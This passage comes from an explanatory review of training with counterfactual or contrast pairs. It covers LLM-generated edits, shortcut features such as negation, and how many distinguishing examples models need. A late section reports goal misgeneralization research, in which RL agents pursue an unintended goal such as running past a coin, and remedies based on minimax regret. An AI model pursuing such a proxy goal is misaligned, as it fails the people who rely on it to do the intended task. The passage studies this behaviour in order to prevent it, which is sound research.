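Howard and colleagues go further and argue that edits needn't be minimal. They think small substitutions often produce unnatural text, and that a writer with more freedom is more likely to reverse the sentiment. Their method keeps what a review is about and rewrites the rest. A program first picks out concepts such as "movie" and "plot devices" by linking the text to ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. A version of the language model GPT-2, trained only on text with the opposite sentiment, then writes a new sentence that must include those concepts. The Dreamcast review became "Unfortunately it's not nearly as good as the dreamcast ps2 version."

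The new sentences were more fluent than the word swaps by a common measure, perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily. Their perplexity was 12.7 in the version closer to the original, compared with 19.3 for human edits and 29.1 and 65.6 for two word-swapping methods. This comparison favours text that a language model wrote. When Howard and colleagues checked 50 of these sentences by hand, only about half had changed sentiment, though even fewer of the word swaps had.

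Larger edits also make a flipping pair somewhat less useful, because fewer unedited features appear with both labels. When Howard and colleagues compared looser and tighter rewrites, classifiers trained on the tighter ones did slightly better on edited test reviews and on two of three outside datasets. Dropping the requirement to keep the concepts lowered accuracy on every test set except the ordinary IMDb reviews. They conclude that the best degree of similarity is somewhere between a minimal edit and an unrelated review.

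### How often are model-written edits valid?

Newer models write coherent text. In *LIBERTy* (2026), annotators rated the coherence of generated texts at 4.79 out of 5 on average. Models are less reliable at changing the label. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 90 English speakers labelled edits by five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The edits changed the label 100% of the time for inference, but 62–87% for news topics and only 42–73% for film reviews, depending on the model and the method. Each figure is based on 45 edits, and the participants agreed with each other only moderately.

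They also tested whether other models could replace the human judges. Even the best automatic judge's results differed from people's by almost 23 percentage points on average. Classifiers trained on the same dataset were usually the most accurate on ordinary test items, but they often matched people poorly on the edits. This may be because an edited copy keeps the original's spurious features but reverses the label, and such classifiers are most likely to be wrong in those cases.

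Several studies instead measure whether a model can edit an input so that its *own* prediction changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Film reviews often needed only a few word swaps, while inference items often needed changes to the people, actions or relations described. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) used tables of numbers as inputs, so the researchers could calculate exactly the smallest edit that would change the prediction. OpenAI's o3 always changed its prediction, but on heart disease data it overshot that minimum by half the dataset's range on average. Across all models, only about 3% of edits were the smallest possible when the prompt did not ask for a minimal change.

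Developers now usually add a checking stage. For *CROP* (2026), GPT-5.1 changed one condition in each of some 17,400 maths problems, and a separate call to the same model reviewed the results. After one round of repairs, 95.4% of the problems had an accepted edit, but this is weaker evidence than a human check because the same model wrote and reviewed the edits. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used GPT-4o to write invariance edits that removed a suspect feature, a different model to check the meaning, and a program to test whether the feature was gone. When an edit was rejected, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again.

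Matton and colleagues used a stricter process to change the gender of people in short biographies. Claude Opus replaced pronouns, titles, first names and names inside e-mail addresses, and could mark an edit as infeasible. Claude Sonnet judged each result, and five automatic checks covered features such as length and leftover gender markers. The researchers discarded any edit that failed. A drawback of strict filtering is that the surviving items are the ones that are easy to edit.

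For question answering, the editor changes a passage so that it supports a different answer. Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *CoffeQA*, check that a model gives the new answer when it reads the new passage, and that it does so because of the passage. For the second check, they compute the model's loss on the new answer with and without the passage, and divide the first by the second. A ratio near one means the passage made little difference.

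An edit can be valid and still leave a trace that predicts the label. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that models often reverse a meaning by adding "not". If most copies with one label contain an added "not", the word becomes a shortcut for predicting that label. *PROSE* (2026) rewrites the facts of criminal cases so that the charge no longer holds. To avoid such shortcuts, it bans phrases such as "not guilty" from the edited text. Matton and colleagues put equal numbers of edited biographies in both classes so that signs of editing would not favour either label.

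### When a clean edit is impossible

Keeping an edit small sometimes conflicts with keeping the problem consistent. One problem in *CROP* asks about the arithmetic mean of 9, 99, 999 and so on up to nine nines, and includes the condition that the digits of the answer are all different. Changing "arithmetic mean" to "median" is a minimal edit, but the digits of the median, 99,999, are all the same, so the editor has to change a second condition.

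A more general difficulty is that an edit meant to change one property of a text also changes others, because words carry several properties at once. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every such edit a "compound treatment". When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence of each question, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

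In training, an unintended change of phrasing matters more in flipping pairs than in invariance pairs. A model that should ignore a patient's gender should also ignore a slight change of phrasing, so an invariance pair that changes both does little harm. In a flipping pair, the label changes too, so the model can learn to predict it from the phrasing instead of from the intended change.

Varying the wording across pairs helps because accidental changes then tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help with changes that nearly always accompany the edit. For example, making a text negative might usually take more words than making it positive. CROP addresses this by rewriting both sides of each pair, using GPT-5.1 to produce a paraphrase of each problem as well as the altered version. In one published example, the two rewrites are identical except that a cook inherits $500 in one and $600 in the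 other.

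## Do pairs teach more than the same number of ordinary examples?

The earliest evidence for pairs looked very strong. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on 1,707 original film reviews and tested them on 488 others, both as written and edited to reverse their sentiment. A recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time, scored 79.3% on the originals but 55.7% on the edited versions. After training on the 1,707 reviews together with their edited copies, the same kind of network scored 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the edited versions.

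BERT trained on the originals alone lost only about five points on the edited reviews, much less than the first recurrent network. The second recurrent network was trained on twice as many reviews as the first, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the pairing helped or just the extra data.

### Film reviews with the amount of data held fixed

To find out, a researcher has to keep the number of training items the same and swap some of the ordinary examples for edited copies. Kaushik and colleagues did this too, though their headline result doesn't use it. They compared 1,700 reviews plus 1,700 edited copies with 3,400 ordinary reviews, and also tested the classifiers on Amazon reviews, Twitter messages and Yelp reviews. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of their five models. (It gives the recurrent network 81.5% on the originals, where the paper's text has 81.7%.)

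| Model and training data | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, ordinary | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| SVM, pairs | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| Recurrent network, ordinary | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| Recurrent network, pairs | 81.5 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 68.7 | 86.2 |
| BERT, ordinary | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
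| BERT, pairs | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

So for film reviews, the pairs taught more. On original reviews, the SVM and BERT scored a point or two lower with the pairs, as the linear model leads us to expect, because genre helps predict the label there. The pairs did better everywhere else in the table. Across all five models and the three outside datasets, they did better in 14 of 15 comparisons and were less than a point behind in the other.

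The recurrent network and BERT were both less accurate on edited reviews after training on 19,000 ordinary reviews (68.0% and 88.3%) than after training on 3,400 items that included pairs. Adding the 1,700 edited copies to the 19,000 raised BERT's accuracy on edited reviews to 93.9% and left its accuracy on originals at 93.2%.

However, the edited reviews are a somewhat easy test for a classifier trained on pairs, because the same pool of crowd workers, following the same instructions, wrote the edits in both the training and test data. A recurrent network trained only on edited reviews scored 89.1% on other edited reviews but only 62.5% on originals, and BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. A classifier trained on pairs may therefore do well partly because it has learned how these editors write. The Amazon, Twitter and Yelp tests don't have this problem,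 and BERT's gains on them are smaller, at about four to five points.

### Inference, where the advantage disappears

The result was different for natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The edited dataset starts with about 1,700 seed items from SNLI, a large collection, and adds four edited versions of each, two with a new first sentence and two with a new second one. This makes about 8,300 items in total.

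When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on this set, it scored 67.1% on edited test items, compared with 55.4% after training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI items. Even training on 500,000 ordinary items raised its score only to 64.3%. On ordinary test items, though, training on the pairs lowered its score by about four points (73.5% against 77.8%).

The pairs also weakened a well-known shortcut. The people who wrote the second sentences for SNLI left clues in them, so a classifier can often guess the label without reading the first sentence. A recurrent network that received only the second sentence scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary items. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.7%. With the edited dataset, the network scored 44.0%, because that dataset repeats the same second sentence with different first sentences and labels, which makes the second sentence alone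 a much poorer guide to the label.

Huang and colleagues tested how the classifiers handle text from elsewhere, which none of these results show. They trained RoBERTa, a model like BERT with more pretraining, on three different sets: the 8,300 items with edits, 8,300 ordinary SNLI items (five different samples), and the 1,700 seed items alone. For each set, they did 20 training runs with varied settings. They then tested the models on 20,000 items from MNLI, which poses the same task with sentences from ten other sources.

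The models trained with edits did better on MNLI than the models trained on the seeds alone, but no better than the models trained on the same number of ordinary items.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits mostly contributed variety of language. Adding the edits to the seeds roughly doubled the number of distinct four-word sequences, but the ordinary set still had far more. If variety is what helps a model with unfamiliar text, a dataset with five versions of each item is a poor way to get it.

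One test used MNLI items with the phrase "and false is not true" added to the second sentence. The phrase doesn't change the meaning, but it contains a negation, which models often treat as a sign of contradiction. Models trained on the seeds plus more than 6,000 edited items did worse on this test than models trained on ordinary data, and worse even than models trained on only the seeds. On most of the other specialised tests, the two large training sets produced about the same results.

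### When edits are cheaper than new examples

A fair comparison can also account for what each example costs, which matters to a developer with a fixed budget. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) designed the experiments in *More Bang for Your Buck* around that cost, using BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Crowd workers changed up to four words of a question, aiming to reverse its answer, and other workers checked the new answers. This produced a dataset of 17,000 questions from about 4,000 originals.

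Let a new question cost 1 and an edited one cost *r*. If every original question belongs to a group of *c* questions (itself and its edits), then *C* groups cost

*b* = *C* × (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*).

With a budget of *b* = 1,500 and groups of four, this gives:

| Cost of an edit (*r*) | Groups | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1/3 | 750 | 3,000 |

A developer who writes only new questions gets 1,500 at any value of *r*. As edits get cheaper, a developer who uses them gets more questions in total and more distinct originals.

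Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on datasets of separate questions and on datasets of questions grouped with their edited versions. When an edit cost as much as a new question, and the total was 3,700 questions, group size made no difference on two of the three test sets. When an edit cost at most 0.6 times as much as a new question, the groups were better value. In that case, they report, models trained on the groups were 9% more robust to small changes in a question, measured on 339 questions that experts had edited, and did 4.5% better on questions from another dataset.

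The answer therefore depends on whether editing an example takes less money or time than writing a new one, and the estimates disagree. Khashabi and colleagues paid about $0.20 per edited question and guessed that a new one would cost about $0.60. For natural language inference, Huang and colleagues cite a study by Bowman and co-authors in which crowd workers took about as long to edit an item as to write one, which would leave no reason to prefer edits.

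In the dataset with groups of four, the 3,700 questions came from only 951 groups, yet on two of the tests, training on them worked as well as training on 3,700 unrelated questions. This is encouraging because a developer working in a language with few real examples, or on a product with few users so far, may not be able to get more originals at any price but can still edit the existing ones.

### The editors' habits

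Why should pairs work well for film reviews and not for inference? Joshi and He looked for the answer in what editors actually change. They used linguistic rules to sort the edits in two datasets, the inference data and the BoolQ questions, into six types. These are the counts for inference, seeds included:

| Type of edit | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase swap | the actor "saw" the director → "had just met" | 2,760 |
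| Word swap | "swimming" → "running" | 1,568 |
| Insertion | "man" → "tall man" | 1,462 |
| Deletion | "lazy person" → "person" | 562 |
| Quantity | "many children" → "three children" | 344 |
| Negation | adding or removing "not" | 200 |

Three of the types make up 84% of the items. The linear model predicts that, for partial edits, a model learns only from the kinds of change it has seen. If so, training on one type should help little with the others and may do harm.

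Joshi and He tested this by training RoBERTa on 700 seed items and 700 edits of a single type, and comparing it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI items. Each column below gives the percentage accuracy on edits of one type, averaged over five runs.

| Training data (1,400 items) | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase swap | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
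| Word-swap pairs | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertion pairs | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase-swap pairs | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Word-swap pairs and insertion pairs each beat ordinary examples by more than four points on their own type of edit. On other types, they did worse than ordinary examples in nine of ten cases, and the model trained on insertions scored 14 points lower on negation. Phrase-swap pairs generalized better to other types, which Joshi and He attribute to the category's breadth, since replacing a phrase can make almost any of the other changes.

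Pairs gave much better results in the BoolQ version of the experiment. Because a model trained only on edited questions did no better than guessing, Joshi and He replaced some of the 9,427 ordinary training questions so that the set stayed the same size but included 683 items from pairs of one type. This raised accuracy on edited questions in 13 of the 15 comparisons, usually even when the type of edit differed from the one in the training pairs. Training with word-swap pairs, for instance, raised accuracy on phrase swaps from 69.0% to 80.8%. Only negation pairs lowered accuracy, by two to three points on word swaps and phrase swaps.

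The difference may be that the pairs here made up only about 7% of the data, and the ordinary questions could still teach the model about everything the editors hadn't changed. But these tests, like the edited film reviews, used questions from the same group of editors, so they can't show whether the benefit extends to other people's questions.

### Variety and amount

Mixing the types of edit helps, as we would expect if narrow edits are the problem. Joshi and He kept the total at 1,400 inference items, started with insertions alone, and added one type at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types grew. With all six types, the model trained on pairs did better than one trained on 1,400 ordinary items.

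Huang and colleagues saw no advantage on the same test, and the size of the training set explains the difference. When Joshi and He increased the amount of both kinds of data together, the pairs did better on MNLI only below about 2,000 items. Above that, the ordinary examples caught up and then overtook them. Huang and colleagues used 8,300 items, well past that point. For BoolQ, the two kinds of data did about equally well at 1,000 items, and adding more pairs then lowered the model's score on questions from another dataset.

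Pairs plausibly help most when data is scarce, because a few labelled items fit many possible boundaries between the classes. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) compares edited copies to pegs that hold the boundary in place, since each lies just across it from its original. But these copies fix the boundary only where edits have been made. Further ordinary examples keep adding new situations, while further edits mostly repeat earlier ones, and more data doesn't stop the model from neglecting features that were never edited.

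This may also explain why pairs worked better for film reviews than for inference items, although none of these experiments tested it directly. A reviewer expresses an opinion repeatedly, so an editor who wants to reverse it has to change words throughout the text. One edited review can therefore cover much of the intended feature. In an inference item, changing a single word is often enough, so the editor has no reason to change the rest.

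The model's pretraining also matters. Joshi and He trained BERT and RoBERTa either on the inference pairs or on the same number of ordinary items, then tested them on MNLI. BERT did about equally well with pairs (60.2%) and ordinary items (59.7%), but RoBERTa did worse with pairs (70.0%) than with ordinary items (73.8%). Joshi and He argue that a better-pretrained model can already learn rare but useful features from ordinary examples, so pairs help it less, while the narrowness of the edits still hurts performance. The film review results partly fit this pattern. Replacing ordinary reviews with pairs raised accuracy on edited reviews by 32 points for the recurrent network and nine for BERT.

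### How pairs made the negation shortcut worse

Joshi and He also found the cause of the poor results on negation. They counted the labels of items whose second sentence contained "no", "not" or "n't". Most of these items were contradictions in the seed data, and the proportion was even higher in the edited data. The edits had strengthened the association between negation and contradiction that people hoped they would remove.

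On the items with "and false is not true" added, a model trained on ordinary data scored 57.5% and one trained on pairs scored 49.6%. Since that phrase is odd enough to confuse a model for other reasons, Joshi and He also used unaltered MNLI items that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. On these, the scores were 63.3% and 55.7%, a gap of almost the same size, so the result doesn't depend on the added phrase.

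Something similar happened with word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. Models tend to treat high overlap as a sign that the second sentence follows. Among items with more than 90% overlap, the second sentence followed even more often in the edited data than in the seeds. On a test designed to expose this habit, models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the items where the second sentence doesn't follow, so the pairs could not have lowered the score much.

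The same dataset therefore weakened one shortcut (guessing from the second sentence alone) and strengthened two others. Whether a set of pairs removes a spurious feature depends on how the edits distribute that feature across the labels, and telling editors to make minimal changes doesn't control this.

### Features that matter but don't settle the answer

Negation is also hard to deal with because a model shouldn't ignore it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* uses measures of necessity and sufficiency to separate two kinds of feature that researchers often lump together as spurious. The name of a film's director is *irrelevant* to whether a review is positive, because adding, removing or changing it doesn't change the label. The word "not" is *necessary but insufficient*, because removing it from a sentence will often change the label, but its presence alone isn't enough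 to determine the label.

A common remedy for spurious features is to balance the data, by choosing or weighting the training items so that the feature occurs equally often with every label. For an irrelevant feature this works well. The only link between the director's name and the label came from the way somebody collected the reviews, and balancing breaks it, after which the model has no reason to use the name. Four very short reviews show why negation is different:

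| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| good | positive |
| not good | negative |
| bad | negative |
| not bad | positive |

This dataset is already balanced, because "not" occurs once with each label. But a model that ignores "not" will get at least two of the four examples wrong. The model has to learn how "not" combines with the word after it, and balancing the dataset doesn't teach that.

The paper tests the difference between irrelevant and necessary features on MNLI with RoBERTa. The researchers used exclamation marks as the irrelevant feature, adding two to some items. They used word overlap as the necessary feature, forming one group of items with more than 80% overlap and another with less than 20%. They balanced the labels in each group, then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. The exclamation marks made little difference, so the model could ignore them. Models trained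 on high-overlap items did badly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap did not predict the label during training.

The examples in the paper suggest why. If the first sentence mentions "the whole week" and the second "the entire week", inferring the second from the first requires knowing that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms. Inferring "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada" requires knowing that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels among examples with high word overlap doesn't supply the knowledge needed for those with low overlap. The researchers also tried removing the information about overlap from the model's internal representation, which lowered accuracy considerably, whereas removing the information about exclamation marks barely lowered it.

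This distinction determines which pairs to make. An irrelevant feature calls for invariance pairs, such as the same review with another director's name. Adding "not" usually changes the correct label, so an invariance pair that adds it would usually be mislabeled. Flipping pairs can teach negation, but only if they go in both directions. Suppose every editor turns praise into complaint by inserting "not", so that the data contains only the first two rows of the table. Then "not" predicts the negative label perfectly, and a model that has learned this will misread "not bad". With all four rows, a model can't label every example correctly by ignoring "not" or by relying on it alone.

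Crowd workers are unlikely to produce such sets of four if nobody tells them which feature to vary. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* therefore proposes edits that control one specific feature, rather than letting the editor choose. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that experts choose the shortcuts for crowd workers to target.

### Few fair tests on larger language models

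All the experiments so far used older classifiers with at most a few hundred million parameters, each trained for a single task. If the difference between BERT and RoBERTa is a guide, pairs of this kind should matter even less for much larger models with much more pretraining. But that extrapolates from two models, and few people have checked it. Kehelella and Dutta write that the use of edited data for fine-tuning large language models "has received limited attention".

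Most of the recent experiments also use the comparison that favored pairs in 2019, training one model on original items and another on the same items plus edited copies. Wang and colleagues did this with BERT and 500 originals, and *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* and *iFlip* (2026) use the same design. A gain in such an experiment could come from the extra data alone, so a loss is more informative. *Macro* (2026) compares several ways of generating edits in different languages. The edits from one method lowered accuracy on both test datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%, even though they gave the model more training data.

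In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to judge whether a response meets some criterion, such as being free of made-up facts. For each training response, another model wrote a second response to the same request that should get the opposite verdict, and the judge also learned to identify which of the two met the criterion. The judge's average score across six criteria rose from 87.9 to 90.4 out of 100.

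However, the number of training rows also nearly doubled, from 900 to 1,790 for one of the criteria, and each condition had only one training run. Some of the new responses were not small edits. In the paper's example, one response explains how to pickpocket a stranger, while the other refuses and offers advice on personal safety, so they differ in tone and purpose throughout.

Zangooei and colleagues also trained judges on the comparisons alone, with nearly as many rows as there were single responses. These judges scored only 75.9, compared with 74.5 for the model without any training. This is close to a test with equal amounts of data, but it is better evidence about format than about contrast, because the judges had practised choosing between two responses and then had to assess one at a time.

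Kehelella and Dutta ran the best-controlled recent test. They studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", on questions about a given passage. One student trained on *k* ordinary questions, and another trained on half as many plus an edited copy of each, in which the passage supported a different answer. They tested five values of *k*, from 16 to 256, with five random seeds for each. Scores measure how closely the words of the student's answer match those of the correct one.

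| Test | T5 student, ordinary | T5 student, pairs | Qwen2.5 student, ordinary | Qwen2.5 student, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as in training | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| Other datasets | 53.4 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Passages with altered answers | 66.7 | 69.6 | 49.2 | 53.6 |

Training on pairs scored higher in every comparison, though by about a point or less on other datasets. With Qwen2.5, the largest gain came on passages where the researchers had replaced the true answer with another of the same kind. The student model has to follow such a passage even where the passage conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining, and the edited copies train it directly to do that.

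The baseline has a serious weakness. For both students, Kehelella and Dutta picked the questions on which the teacher was least sure of its answer, and their appendix shows that these are the worst ordinary questions to train on. A student scored about 66 after training on 100 of these questions and 72 to 73 after training on 100 from the rest of the data, a difference more than twice as large as the gain from pairs. The student trained on pairs had only half as many of these questions, which could account for some of its advantage. Ordinary questions chosen at random would have made a fairer baseline. The students are also small, with 220 million parameters for T5 and 1.5 billion for Qwen2.5.

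Edits now cost very little because a language model can write them. Khashabi and colleagues considered the extreme case of free edits and found that, with 1,000 groups, results kept improving as each group grew from one question to four. But a language model can also write new questions for about the same price as edits, and when the prices were equal, they found little advantage to either.

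## How many distinguishing examples does it take to settle which feature a model uses?

Suppose a shop gives a refund only if the customer has the receipt, the item is unused and the return comes within 30 days. A learner has to work out this rule from the shop's decisions. It knows that the rule has the form "all of these conditions must hold", but not which of five recorded features are conditions. The other two features are that the customer was polite and that they paid by card. The shop approved one request with all five features, and the learner then sees its decision on five edited copies, each missing one feature:

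| Feature removed | Decision | So the feature is |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | refuse | required |
| Unused item | refuse | required |
| Return within 30 days | refuse | required |
| Politeness | approve | not required |
| Payment by card | approve | not required |

One positive item and five edits identify the rule exactly, and *n* features would take *n* edits. No method can guarantee fewer, because each of the five features may or may not be a condition, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible rules, and a yes-or-no decision can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. If the requests are random instead, with each feature present half the time independently of the others, the learner needs about 26 on average. The shop approves only one in eight of them, and more than half of the refused ones lack several conditions, so those refusals don't show which condition mattered.

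Suppose the shop accepts either a receipt or a bank statement as proof of purchase, and a customer brings both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the outcome, so single edits suggest that neither document matters, although removing both would lead to a refusal. For an "any of" rule, the learner should start from a customer with no documents and add one at a time. If the rule could be any combination of conditions, the learner has to see every combination of features, which means 32 cases for five features and over a million for 20.

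Text often follows "or" rules, in which any one of several features is enough to determine the label. A review that praises the plot, the acting and the music stays positive if an editor removes any one of the compliments. Shortcuts can work the same way. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) points out that in natural language inference, unrelated words such as "no" and "sleeping" can each predict the label. If a sentence contains both, deleting "sleeping" may leave a model's answer unchanged even though the model relies on that word.

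So the number of examples needed depends on which rules the learner treats as possible and which it prefers. We assumed both for the shop, but researchers have to measure them for a neural network because nobody can look them up.

### More pretraining, fewer distinguishing examples

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa models to classify sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had its main verb in the "-ing" form and contained "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. One template-generated sentence labelled 1 was "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase". Changing "the vase" to "some vase" makes it a distinguishing example, because the label is still 1 but the sentence no longer contains "the", and the two versions together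 form an invariance pair.

The researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with distinguishing sentences whose labels followed the grammar, and compared models with different amounts of pretraining. The table shows the overall pattern across 20 tasks.

| Words of pretraining text | When the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was still incomplete at 1% (100 sentences) |
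| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% (30 to 100 sentences) |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% (10 to 30 sentences) |
| About 30 billion | Already partway there with no distinguishing sentences |

The models with less pretraining could mostly represent the grammatical features already. When Warstadt and colleagues gave them labels that fitted only the grammatical rule, nearly all learned it, though two features took 100 million words of pretraining. The models came to prefer grammatical features only after much more pretraining.

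The number of distinguishing examples needed also depended on the rival feature. Without distinguishing examples, most models ignored sentence length but tended strongly to rely on capitalisation. In a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against title case, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 distinguishing sentences to follow the grammar reliably, while the model pretrained on 30 billion words needed ten.

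### How easily a model can read each feature

Lovering and colleagues tried to predict such differences. They hypothesized that a model needs less evidence against a spurious feature when the intended feature is easier to extract from its internal representations. To measure how hard a feature is to extract, they counted the bits needed to tell someone who already has the model's representations of a set of items which of those items have the feature. The number is low when a classifier quickly learns to detect the feature from the representations.

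In the first experiment, a small network was trained on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of a 2. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which is equally easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training sequences contained a 2 without a 1. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, which was harder to detect and took about a thousand times as many bits, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of its training sequences contained a 2 without the intended feature.

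They then tested language models on 20 pairs of features in English sentences. For example, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't, because "ever" has to fall within the scope of the negation. The spurious feature is that the sentence contains a negative word. For each pair of features, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of distinguishing sentences, from 0% to 50% of the training data, at which the model performed almost perfectly. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the smaller this share was, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the intended feature was easier to extract, models often needed no distinguishing sentences.

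This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't vary how extractable a feature was to see whether the required share changed. If the relation is causal, a developer could estimate, before collecting any pairs, which features will need many. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tests the idea in models that learn from rewards instead of labels and finds that they favor more extractable features.

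### Moving the coin in some of the levels

The agent that ran past the coin had trained only on levels with the coin at the end. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. With their usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000.

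How far the goal moves during training also matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agents learned to get coins placed anywhere. But when they placed cheese at random within a region in the top right corner of a maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because location was already an imperfect guide in smaller regions.

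The smallest share above zero that they tried was 2%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested shares from 0.001% to 10% in three simpler maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and ordinary training produced agents that headed for the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. Training also needed about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but about 1% in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

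They also prove why a small share of distinguishing levels can fail. If rewards are scaled so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. Its average reward is therefore at most *α* below the best possible, where *α* is the share of distinguishing levels. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it can stop anywhere within *ε* of the best average, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, the corner-seeking agent is an acceptable result. The proof shows only that the reward doesn't rule this agent out, not that training will produce it.

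The proposed remedy is to train mostly on the levels where the agent's *regret* is highest, instead of sampling levels at a fixed rate. Regret on a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward the agent gets. A corner-seeking agent has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it isn't, however rarely that happens. The training program keeps a store of levels and estimates the agent's regret on each to choose which to train on. If training gets within *ε* of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent is within *ε* of the best average reward on any mix of levels, so the wrong goal can't persist just because the levels that expose it are rare.

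In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. The best version, which also made small edits to the stored levels, worked in all three games at 0.001%. But this version was given the exact maximum reward for every level, which a developer rarely knows. When it estimated the maximum from the best result so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, where agents rarely found a good result in the distinguishing levels.

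The method also needs distinguishing levels. When the training distribution contained none, it failed unless the edits could create them. The reward must also be correct on those levels, which are the ones a developer is least likely to have thought about. Correct rewards there may not always be necessary, though. In *CoinRun*, another agent kept learning on levels with moved coins, without any information about rewards on them, and its goal still generalised correctly.

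### Letting a model choose its own examples

A developer with a lot of unlabelled data can use the model to choose which items to label, a method called active learning. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) used a simple form of it in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*. They trained a model on a few labelled items, had it predict labels for the rest, obtained labels for the items on which it was least confident, and trained it again. For comparison, they also tried labelling items chosen at random.

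One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has pictures of land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, so only one picture in 20 is a distinguishing example. In another, Treeperson, pictures with people usually show buildings and pictures without people usually show trees. The other two datasets, Amazon reviews and wildlife-camera photographs, have no single planted shortcut.

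| Dataset | Gain in accuracy with the same number of labels | Random labels needed for each chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 points | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 9 points | 1.8 |
| Treeperson | 2 points | 1.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 1 point | 1.3 |

(The last column compares how many labels each method needed to reach the random method's final accuracy.)

On Waterbirds and Treeperson, the model picked far more items where the two features disagreed than random selection would have, without being told that the background was a problem. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background rose by 25 points.

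Choosing the items a model was least certain about worked only with pretrained models. For image models without pretraining, it was no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could separate the combinations of bird and background much better using a pretrained model's representations. A model that represents both features can be uncertain when they conflict. By the same logic, a model that represents only the background will be confidently wrong about a duck in a forest, so this method won't select that image for labeling.

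Active learning can also select only images that are already in the unlabeled pool. Editing can create new ones, but someone has to know which feature to edit. The two approaches could be combined by using the model's uncertainty to identify a feature and then editing images to make pairs that differ in it, though these experiments didn't test that.

### Prompts whose examples fit two tasks

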